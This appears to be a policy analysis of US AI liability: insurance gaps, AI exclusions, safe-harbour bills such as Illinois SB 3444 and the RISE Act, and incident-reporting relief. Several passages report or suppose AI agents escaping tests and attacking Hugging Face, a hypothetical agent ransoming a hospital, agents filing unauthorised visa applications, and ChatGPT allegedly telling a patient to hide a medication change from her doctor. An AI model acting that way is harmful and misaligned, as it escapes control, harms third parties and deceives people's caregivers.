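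Setting money aside in this way makes it easier to pay a claim, but the developer still bears the whole loss. It therefore still has a reason to be careful, but the public loses an outside insurer who might inspect the company. Insurers' refusal to cover these claims in full did not stop the two developers from selling the products that gave rise to them. The developers looked for other ways to pay.

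Insurers give several reasons for their caution. Kalinich, of the broker Aon, said that the industry could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that became a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate future ones. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, insurers have not agreed on what AI is either. One policy defines it by its use of human-defined objectives, and another by its autonomy and ability to adapt. Some policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most large language models.

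A liability cap would limit the largest possible claim, but it would not remove these difficulties or raise the insurance cover available from today's $50 million to $20 billion.

Insurance is still worth having even if it would pay for only a small part of a disaster, because insurers often test a model in simulations before they agree to a policy. The Journal describes this as an audit in practice. Developers can show the result to regulators and investors.

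Underwriters also ask AI companies for evaluation results, bias tests and descriptions of their human oversight. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), the lawyer David Halbreich warns that an insurer may treat these answers as guarantees and use them to refuse a claim. Halbreich represents policyholders, so he sees cases where this happens.

The danger also applies to directors and officers insurance, which protects executives. The investor David Sacks, a member of the White House task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes deny this cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. He meant this to strengthen a voluntary industry agreement, but it could also discourage staff from writing such reports, much as lawsuits can discourage developers from running safety studies. Insurers could avoid this problem by denying cover only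 to executives who ignored or hid a report.

### Insurance for businesses that use AI

A hospital that uses a chatbot to draft discharge letters needs different cover from the company that trained the model. The hospital's existing policy may pay if an error by the chatbot injures a patient, because most policies predate generative AI and neither include nor exclude it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks insurers now bear are silent.

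Insurance policies that cover AI losses without mentioning AI may not continue to do so. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three of them.

| Form | What the insurer no longer pays for |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation, arising from generative AI |
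| CG 40 48 | Only harms such as defamation and invasion of privacy |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage arising from a business's products or finished work |

The number of businesses that have lost cover is less clear. Insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, according to a review of state records reported by Bloomberg Law. But a filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion and does not add it to any policy. An AIG spokesman told the Journal that his company adopts the standard forms automatically, and AIG and Chubb can apply the exclusions in future. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited, and suggests that older exclusions for cyber incidents or professional services are a greater worry for now.

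People who sell insurance services describe the change more dramatically. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) cites Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies evidence about AI risk to underwriters, as saying that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) tells brokers that most of their clients have not checked whether they are covered. If that is right, the exclusions cannot yet have deterred many of those clients from using AI, because they have not noticed the gap. The effect would come later, after insurers first refuse large claims.

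Competition among insurers may slow the spread of AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step". It said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insisted on an exclusion.

Shielding developers from liability would not solve the hospital's problem and could make it worse. Suppose a garbled letter injures a patient, who wins $10 million, and the court blames the developer for 60% of the harm and the hospital for 40%. Today the developer owes $6 million. If a statute makes the developer immune, either the patient loses that $6 million or, in states that let a victim collect all damages from one wrongdoer, the hospital owes the full $10 million. A hospital whose insurance policy excludes generative AI would have to pay that sum itself. This would give hospitals a stronger reason not to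 buy the model, even though the law was meant to increase the supply of AI.

### Where a chilling effect is more likely

Frontier developers are rich, fast-growing and used to lawsuits. Liability might still hold back AI in fields where claims are common and profits are small, or at companies that cannot absorb a large damages award.

**Medicine.** In principle, developers are most likely to hold back here, because illness and death are common and patients often sue. Ramakrishnan worried that a strictly liable developer would train its model to refuse medical questions. So far OpenAI has instead expanded its health services. It launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and it says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. If health answers cost OpenAI $1 billion a year in damages, it would pay about 6 cents a week for each of these people. OpenAI stresses that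 the service is not a substitute for professional care. It might have said so without any threat of lawsuits, but the disclaimer could also help it defend one.

The Wan case could change this calculation. Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping her epilepsy medicine in about 25 days and told her not to mention it to her doctor. Their lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to prevent this, because its published rules for its models do not let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, while the rules on medical advice have less force.

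The contrast fits the view that liability shapes what models refuse to do, since copyright is where developers have faced claims worth billions. A simpler explanation is that few customers need a chatbot to recite a novel, while millions want to know about their medicines. If the family wins, OpenAI might refuse to plan dosage changes but still explain side effects. Whether that would be a loss depends on how many patients such plans help and how many they harm.

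A lawyer who files a document citing cases invented by an AI tool is still answerable to the client and the court. Professional liability (errors and omissions) insurance would normally cover such mistakes, but Lucas reports that AI exclusions are spreading to these policies. A firm without cover might forbid the tool or check its work more carefully. The firm bears the risk in either case, so shielding the developer from liability would not reassure it.

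**Robotics.** Robots can physically injure people, so general liability cover matters more to their makers than to a software company. The standard exclusion for products would remove cover for injuries arising from generative AI, which increasingly controls robots. A small robot maker that could not replace this cover might keep a product out of factories. This is one of the more plausible ways a lack of insurance could hold back a product, but it is unknown how many makers have held one back for this reason.

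A small developer with $5 million cannot lose more than that, so liability alone gives it little reason to withhold a product, and a liability cap of $20 billion would make no difference to it. Its customers may have more influence. Bloomberg Law advises businesses to require insurance in their contracts with AI suppliers. If a hospital insists on $10 million of cover and no insurer will provide it, the developer loses the sale however confident it is in its model. A $50 million policy, which is trivial for Anthropic, could be enough to secure that sale. The lack of insurance may favour large developers in such cases, because they can show customers their own cash instead.

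**Open-weight models.** Some AI insurance policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. This suits a model on the developer's own servers much better than one that strangers can download and modify. But harm from a private copy is harder to trace, so the developer may expect to pay less for it. That lower expected liability may well outweigh the poorer insurance cover.

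### Whether developers expect to pay in full

Developers may release models freely because they expect to pay for only a small part of the harm their models cause. If so, their record of releases shows that liability is not too heavy, but not that it is heavy enough.

Developers will probably pay for only part of the harm their AI causes. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, and so will not sue the developer. Courts sometimes limit a company's liability because they consider an "enormous" or "indeterminate" amount unfair. When harm falls on many people in several places, each may lose too little to justify a lawsuit. Some harms, such as interference in an election, do not fit tort law at all. A final judgment can also take years or decades.

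These obstacles multiply. Suppose a model causes $1 billion of expected harm a year. Victims trace half of the harm to the model and win damages for 40% of what they trace. The money is due five years later, and at an interest rate of 10% a dollar owed in five years costs the developer 62 cents today. For each dollar of harm, it expects to pay

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.124

or about 12 cents. The table shows how two models would fare, ignoring benefits that the developer cannot charge for.

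| Model | Yearly profit before damages | Expected harm | Released if the developer pays in full? | Released if it pays 12 cents on the dollar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 billion | $1 billion | yes | yes |
| B | $300 million | $1 billion | no | yes |

If developers pay 12 cents on the dollar, both models reach the market, and both releases seem to show that liability does not obstruct innovation. Only the release of model B is a mistake. An outsider would have to know the expected harm to recognise this, and even the developer can only estimate it.

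On these figures, a liability shield would achieve very little. Removing the last 12 cents of liability per dollar of harm would bring to market only models that earn less than $124 million a year while causing $1 billion of harm. Such a model is worth having only if it gives other people very large benefits.

The theory has weaknesses. Anthropic's copyright settlement shows that a developer can face a bill equal to most of its revenue for the year to date, although that claim was unusually easy to trace. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that slow litigation can frighten companies because it is expensive and unpleasant whatever the result. Anthropic can also no longer assume that bankruptcy would limit its payments to a small sum. A developer may take these risks seriously and still decide that release is worthwhile.

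Companies keep private the information that would separate the two explanations. The most useful would be the figure for expected damages, if there is one, that executives see when they decide on a release. It would also help to know which products companies have abandoned, which they rarely announce, and how much they have paid in private settlements over injuries and deaths.

Surveys of businesses that might adopt AI could fill part of the gap, but only if the questions are precise. A manager can name liability as a concern and still buy the product, so a list of concerns will overstate the effect. It would be better to ask which purchases the business dropped, whether it would have gone ahead with insurance, and whether it feared its own liability or the developer's. Researchers could also use the new exclusions to measure behaviour directly. Policies renew at different times and insurers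 are adopting the exclusions unevenly, so researchers could compare how AI use changes at businesses that lose cover with how it changes at similar businesses that still have it.

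## Safe harbours offered in exchange for safety commitments

A developer gains from a safe harbour only if the damages and legal costs it avoids exceed the cost of the safety commitments. Developers who expect to pay for only a small part of the harm their models cause will therefore not give up much for immunity.

### The arithmetic of the bargain

Suppose the safety commitments required for a safe harbour, such as outside testing and stronger security, cost a developer $80 million a year. A developer will refuse the offer if the safe harbour saves it only $50 million a year. If it saves every developer $500 million a year, they will all accept, but most of that saving is money that victims would have received.

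The table assumes that the commitments prevent $200 million of harm a year and that the developer keeps all its other precautions.

| Damages avoided | Legal costs avoided | Value of the shield | Does the developer accept? | Effect on victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $20 million | $50 million | no | none |
| $450 million | $50 million | $500 million | yes | $250 million worse off |
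| $40 million | $60 million | $100 million | yes | $160 million better off |

With the $500 million shield, victims give up $450 million in compensation to avoid $200 million of harm, which leaves them $250 million worse off. If lawyers would have taken a third of the compensation, victims give up only $300 million and are $100 million worse off.

Compensation only moves money from one group to another, so spending $80 million to prevent $200 million of harm is still worthwhile for society. But a developer immune from liability has less reason to keep its other precautions. If it dropped a safeguard that had been preventing $300 million of harm a year, total harm would rise by $100 million.

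The $100 million shield is the best case for a bargain because most of what the developer saves is legal costs. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that legal expenses in product liability exceed $1 for each $1 victims receive, which makes this case plausible, at least for routine injuries.

Certainty can also be worth more to a developer than it costs victims. Suppose the $40 million in expected damages reflects a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $40 billion judgment. A developer that fears bankruptcy might pay $60 million to remove that risk, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they would lose to fires on average. But the risk would shift to hospitals and their patients, who would bear the $40 billion loss if the disaster happened and may be no better able to absorb it than the developer.

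Uncertainty about the rules is easier to reduce without hurting victims, because a legislature can publish clear standards and leave the right to sue in place. Immunity would reduce that uncertainty further only if developers did not trust the standards without it.

Developers also differ in how much liability they expect. A careful firm expecting $50 million in liability would refuse the bargain, while a careless one expecting $500 million would accept it. The safety conditions would then apply to the firm that most needs them, but the firm most likely to lose in court would also receive the largest reward.

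When deciding whether to offer a safe harbour, a government should count only the safety commitments it would not otherwise get. California already requires frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027. If another state offers immunity for publishing the same framework, the public surrenders legal claims in return for almost nothing beyond what the developer already has to do.

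### Private certification

Under Ball's plan, private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers. Certification would require more of developers than publishing a framework. It would protect them from tort claims over their customers' misuse but not from consumer protection or civil rights claims, so the protection would be narrower than full immunity. The suits that eight states brought against OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection law could therefore continue.

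Ball also leaves developers liable when they lose control of their own systems. He gives the example of an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding strangers. In a similar incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which could still sue under Ball's plan.

Misuse could be hard to distinguish from loss of control. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to raise money and the agent decides by itself to hold a hospital's computers to ransom. The developer would call this misuse and claim immunity, while the hospital would call it loss of control. As agents make more decisions for themselves, more lawsuits would depend on this distinction, and the safe harbour would provide less of the certainty Ball wants.

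Ball would let several private bodies compete, which creates a risk that developers will choose the most lenient one. Suppose one body requires precautions that cost $80 million a year, another requires precautions that cost $20 million a year, and either certificate brings immunity worth $500 million. A developer saves $60 million a year by choosing the second body.

Ball's main safeguard is that the government could withdraw a negligent body's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. If a lenient body had a 20% chance of losing its licence each year, the developer's average loss from choosing it would be $100 million of protection, and the strict body would be the better choice. At 10%, the average loss would be $50 million, and the developer would still do better with the lenient body. Officials might also hesitate to remove protection from several large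 companies at once. Requiring each private body to post a bond, which it would forfeit if it ignored violations, would give the body itself more to lose.

The annual audits may also be too infrequent. Ball expects the cost of a given AI capability to fall about tenfold within roughly 12 months. An attack that costs a criminal $1 million at one audit could cost $100,000 by the next, and safeguards that were adequate at the first audit might no longer be adequate by then.

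He is open to limiting the shield to smaller losses, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that, certified developers could either be fully liable or be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise. The presumption would disadvantage victims less than immunity would, since plaintiffs claiming negligence already have to prove carelessness. It would mainly make the certificate stronger evidence in court.

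State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a similar plan in California in 2025 as SB 813. Private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models, and developers could have used the certificates to defend themselves in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The governor later signed a revised version.

The main legal objection to such bargains is that developers would have little reason to go beyond the precautions the law lists, as Weil and Arnold argued in comments for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. The objection is strongest while nobody knows which precautions work best. A careful certifier can reduce the problem by updating its standards, but it can't require a safeguard that nobody has invented.

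### The federal RISE Act of 2025

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower exchange in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use AI to serve their clients. In return, a developer would have to publish a description of the model's abilities and limits and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and keep both up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

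If a doctor relies on an AI model to calculate a dose and the patient is injured, the patient could sue the doctor for malpractice but not the developer for an ordinary mistake. This resembles the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which left patients with a claim against the implant maker. The arrangement makes sense if the doctor can recognise a bad answer and has insurance. But AI exclusions have recently spread to professional policies, which makes coverage less certain, and doctors may find it harder to check models that outperform them.

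The RISE Act requires disclosure but no particular safeguards. A developer that published that its model gave the wrong dose in 2% of tests could keep its immunity without reducing the error rate. Doctors might then choose a better model, so disclosure could still improve safety through competition. That competition would not protect the hospital attacked by a criminal, but the hospital would keep its claim under the bill because no professional was using the model to serve it.

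### Illinois SB 3444

Of the proposals, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have given developers the most protection from liability for very large disasters. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. Developers that met its conditions would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly.

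The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to come from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

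If a criminal had used a model to shut down hundreds of hospitals, the shield would therefore not have protected the developer, even if the damage had reached $10 billion, because a human directed the attack. If an agent had attacked the same hospitals without human direction, the developer could have been immune. Ball's plan would instead shield the developer from claims over the criminal's misuse and leave it liable for the agent that escaped control.

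The thresholds could also have let a developer owe less for causing more harm. Suppose an autonomous agent seriously injured 99 people and each was owed $10 million. A negligent developer would have had to pay $990 million. If the agent had injured one more person, the developer could have owed nothing to any of them.

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol before releasing the model and a transparency report when releasing it. The protocol had to summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, which results would cause concern, how it reduces the risks, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The protocol also had to explain "whether and how" outsiders would assess the model, so a developer could comply by saying that none would. The developer set its own danger thresholds and could remove trade secrets from the published documents.

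A developer had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release". The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor a model it deployed itself, but a developer that stopped monitoring a month after release would still have met this condition. A plaintiff might have argued that stopping was reckless, but recklessness is much harder to prove than carelessness.

Developers did not always need to prepare new documents. The requirements did not apply if a developer foresaw no material difference in abilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a suitable protocol could also comply by accepting the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, or by signing an agreement with a federal agency.

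The federal agreement had more substance than the other conditions. It would have let the agency study and evaluate the developer's models, including for cyber and biological risks, and publish information about models already on the market. But the developer could choose another way to qualify, and the bill did not require it to fix what the agency found. The developer had to certify to the state attorney general that it had signed a suitable agreement. The bill made lying in this certificate a violation but set no penalty.

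The bill would also have treated a developer as compliant if it followed another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. Developers already had to adopt such frameworks in California, so Illinois might have given up its residents' claims in return for work the developers were doing anyway.

The benefit to developers would have been limited too. Illinois has about 4% of the US population, so if a developer expected to pay $500 million a year in liability nationwide, spread evenly by population, immunity in Illinois would have saved it about $20 million a year. That would not have persuaded a developer to accept $80 million of new commitments, but it was enough to make immunity worth having when qualifying for it cost almost nothing.

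OpenAI supported SB 3444 and later disavowed the bill's safe harbour. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI's initial support suggests that it thought the liability protection outweighed the burden of meeting the conditions, although supporting a bill can take little effort and a company can do so for many reasons. Its change of position suggests that even a developer that would benefit from immunity for mass deaths may find it hard to defend in public.

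Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill on 4 February 2026. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on 22 May without having held a floor vote on it.

Another Illinois bill, SB 315, required developers to undergo outside audits without giving them this immunity. It would therefore have obtained a stronger commitment than SB 3444 without limiting victims' claims. The audits may still be weak if the auditors are friendly to developers or the standards are vague, but immunity would not fix either problem.

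| Scheme | Protection for developers | Main limits on the protection | What developers must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's certification | Immunity for customers' misuse | Loss of control, recklessness, deceit and gross negligence | Meet a private body's standards | The private body, every year |
| SB 813 as introduced | A defence in injury and property suits | Applies only to certified models | Obtain a certificate | A private body approved by the state |
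| RISE Act | Immunity when professionals use AI for clients | Recklessness and deliberate misconduct | Publish information about the model | No outside auditor |
| SB 3444 | Immunity for critical harms | Intent and recklessness | Publish a protocol and a report | Nobody, unless the developer chooses a federal agreement |
| SB 315 | None | Not applicable | Undergo audits | Outside auditors |

### Relief for companies that report incidents

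Governments can also offer relief in return for information. AI agents caused a series of security incidents in 2026, and developers often disclosed them weeks or months later. Some incidents became public only after independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's new framework for advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that happen before a model's release.

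The administration first threatened developers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's task force told them in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said it was considering mandatory reporting. He pointed to a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

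On 12 November task force officials took a softer approach, advising federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for at least the next 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. An unnamed official gave the details to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Arabic in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The official said agencies' existing standards for acting against companies might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

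Accounts of the meeting differ on who would benefit. Bloomberg says the aim is to get AI companies to report. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by AI. Reuters mentions operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, who could report attacks without fearing legal consequences. The case for liability relief is much stronger for a bank that suffers an attack than for the developer whose agent carried it out.

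The advice concerns action by regulators and would not stop private lawsuits. Normally, only legislation could remove the hospital's right to sue. Agencies can also ignore the advice. The relief could end before an investigation does, and it is unclear whether an agency could still fine a developer in the thirteenth month for an incident it reported in the eleventh.

Relief from fines alone may not be enough. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $100 million in fines and $50 million in private damages if it became known, and outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering it.

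| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Does it pay to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | $150 million | $45 million | no |
| No fine for companies that report | $50 million | $45 million | no |
| No fine for companies that report, double fine for those that hide | $50 million | $75 million | yes |
| Full fine for everyone, plus $400 million for hiding | $150 million | $165 million | yes |

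If outsiders discovered 40% of incidents, hiding one would cost a developer $60 million on average, and removing the fine for reported incidents would be enough to encourage reporting. Independent researchers therefore make this kind of relief more effective. When they rarely find incidents, the government also needs to punish concealment.

Combining relief with a double fine for hiding an incident also helps victims. If the developer hides the incident, victims can expect to recover only $15 million, because they usually don't learn what happened. If it reports the incident, they can claim the full $50 million. The developer also has slightly more reason to prevent the incident, which now costs it $50 million instead of $45 million. This is a better bargain for the public than SB 3444, because the government gives up its own money and victims keep their claims.

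In a related bargain, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor their networks for attacks and share what they learn. The protections cover the monitoring and sharing but do not excuse whatever made an attack possible. The law is due to lapse in early December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos y* (2026) notes that the government has not explained whether the new relief would replace or extend the 2015 law, which industries would have to report, or whether reporting would be voluntary.

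Some senators would go further than the task force. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objects to a Senate proposal to limit both the liability of big technology companies and states' power to take action against them. Such a statute could affect private suits in a way that advice to agencies cannot.

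### Proposals to increase developers' liability

Most recent proposals in Washington would make developers easier to sue. Even the Trump administration, which has resisted new regulation, has spoken against immunity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that holding AI creators liable for what they build was the "best way to guarantee safety" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

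Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would clarify developers' liability for harm done by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. The draft is therefore aimed at helping third parties, whom a liability shield would hurt most.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which concerns hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to install reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. People who knowingly run an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* adds that federal and state attorneys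 general could sue to stop violations.

The bill's standard for developers is close to negligence, but it would settle against them some questions that now favour them. A developer could no longer argue that it had no duty to stop its agent from hacking. Because the bill covers developers that had "reason to know", claiming ignorance after avoiding safety tests would also be a less reliable defence. The attacked hospital would still have to show which agent was responsible and what safeguards would have been reasonable. The threat of prison may also influence executives more than damages would.

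The broadest liability proposal is a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put forward in March 2026. Developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (Stone, 2026). The draft covers financial losses as well as injuries, so the caterer who lost a month's sales while the hospital was shut might be able to sue. If both the developer and a business using its model contributed to the harm, a victim could collect the full amount from either.

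Blackburn's draft would also bar enforcement of contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. This could affect terms like those described in Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), which reports that one large AI provider's new commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms can't bind an injured third party, but they can determine whether the customer or the developer ultimately pays.

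The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model bill that would make developers strictly liable. In the earlier example, victims bear $500 million of expected harm a year under a negligence rule when the developer is careful. Under strict liability, the developer would owe that amount if it could pay in full.

Strict liability would also make a safe harbour more valuable. A legislature could make developers strictly liable unless they accepted further commitments costing $80 million a year, in which case they would be liable only for negligence. The developer in the example would save up to $500 million by accepting, and victims would keep the negligence claims they have today. Compared with strict liability for all developers, however, victims would give up as much as $500 million. Whether the bargain is a good one therefore depends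 on how realistic that alternative is.

### The new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax' Before His Task Force Confronted Rogue*. Democratic control improves the prospects of Trahan's draft. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks on the day Trahan released her draft. That senator would normally become the committee's chair under a Democratic majority.

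Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and he has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. The Hawley–Murphy bill may have a better chance than a purely Democratic one because it has a Republican sponsor and covers only hacking. Hawley also presents it as a matter of personal responsibility, not regulation. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that his position differs from that of many Republican colleagues, who worry more about competition with China.

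Some proposals to override state AI laws would still allow tort claims. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would bar states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, notes that the draft explicitly preserves state laws of general application and states' authority over deployed models. Ordinary negligence law appears to fall within the exception for general laws, so the hospital could still sue.

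Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October that would override certain state laws. Developers of the most powerful models would have to test them, publish the findings, allow independent evaluation and maintain strong security. With a judge's approval, the government could block a model that posed an immediate danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. SB 3444 would have given developers immunity for disasters of roughly the same size.

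As reported, Anthropic's draft makes these commitments compulsory and offers no immunity in return. A leading developer was therefore asking Congress to require much of what a safe harbour is meant to encourage. The draft may still serve the company's interests, because one federal law could be easier to follow than several state laws, and a rich developer can afford tests that a smaller rival cannot. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on the largest models.
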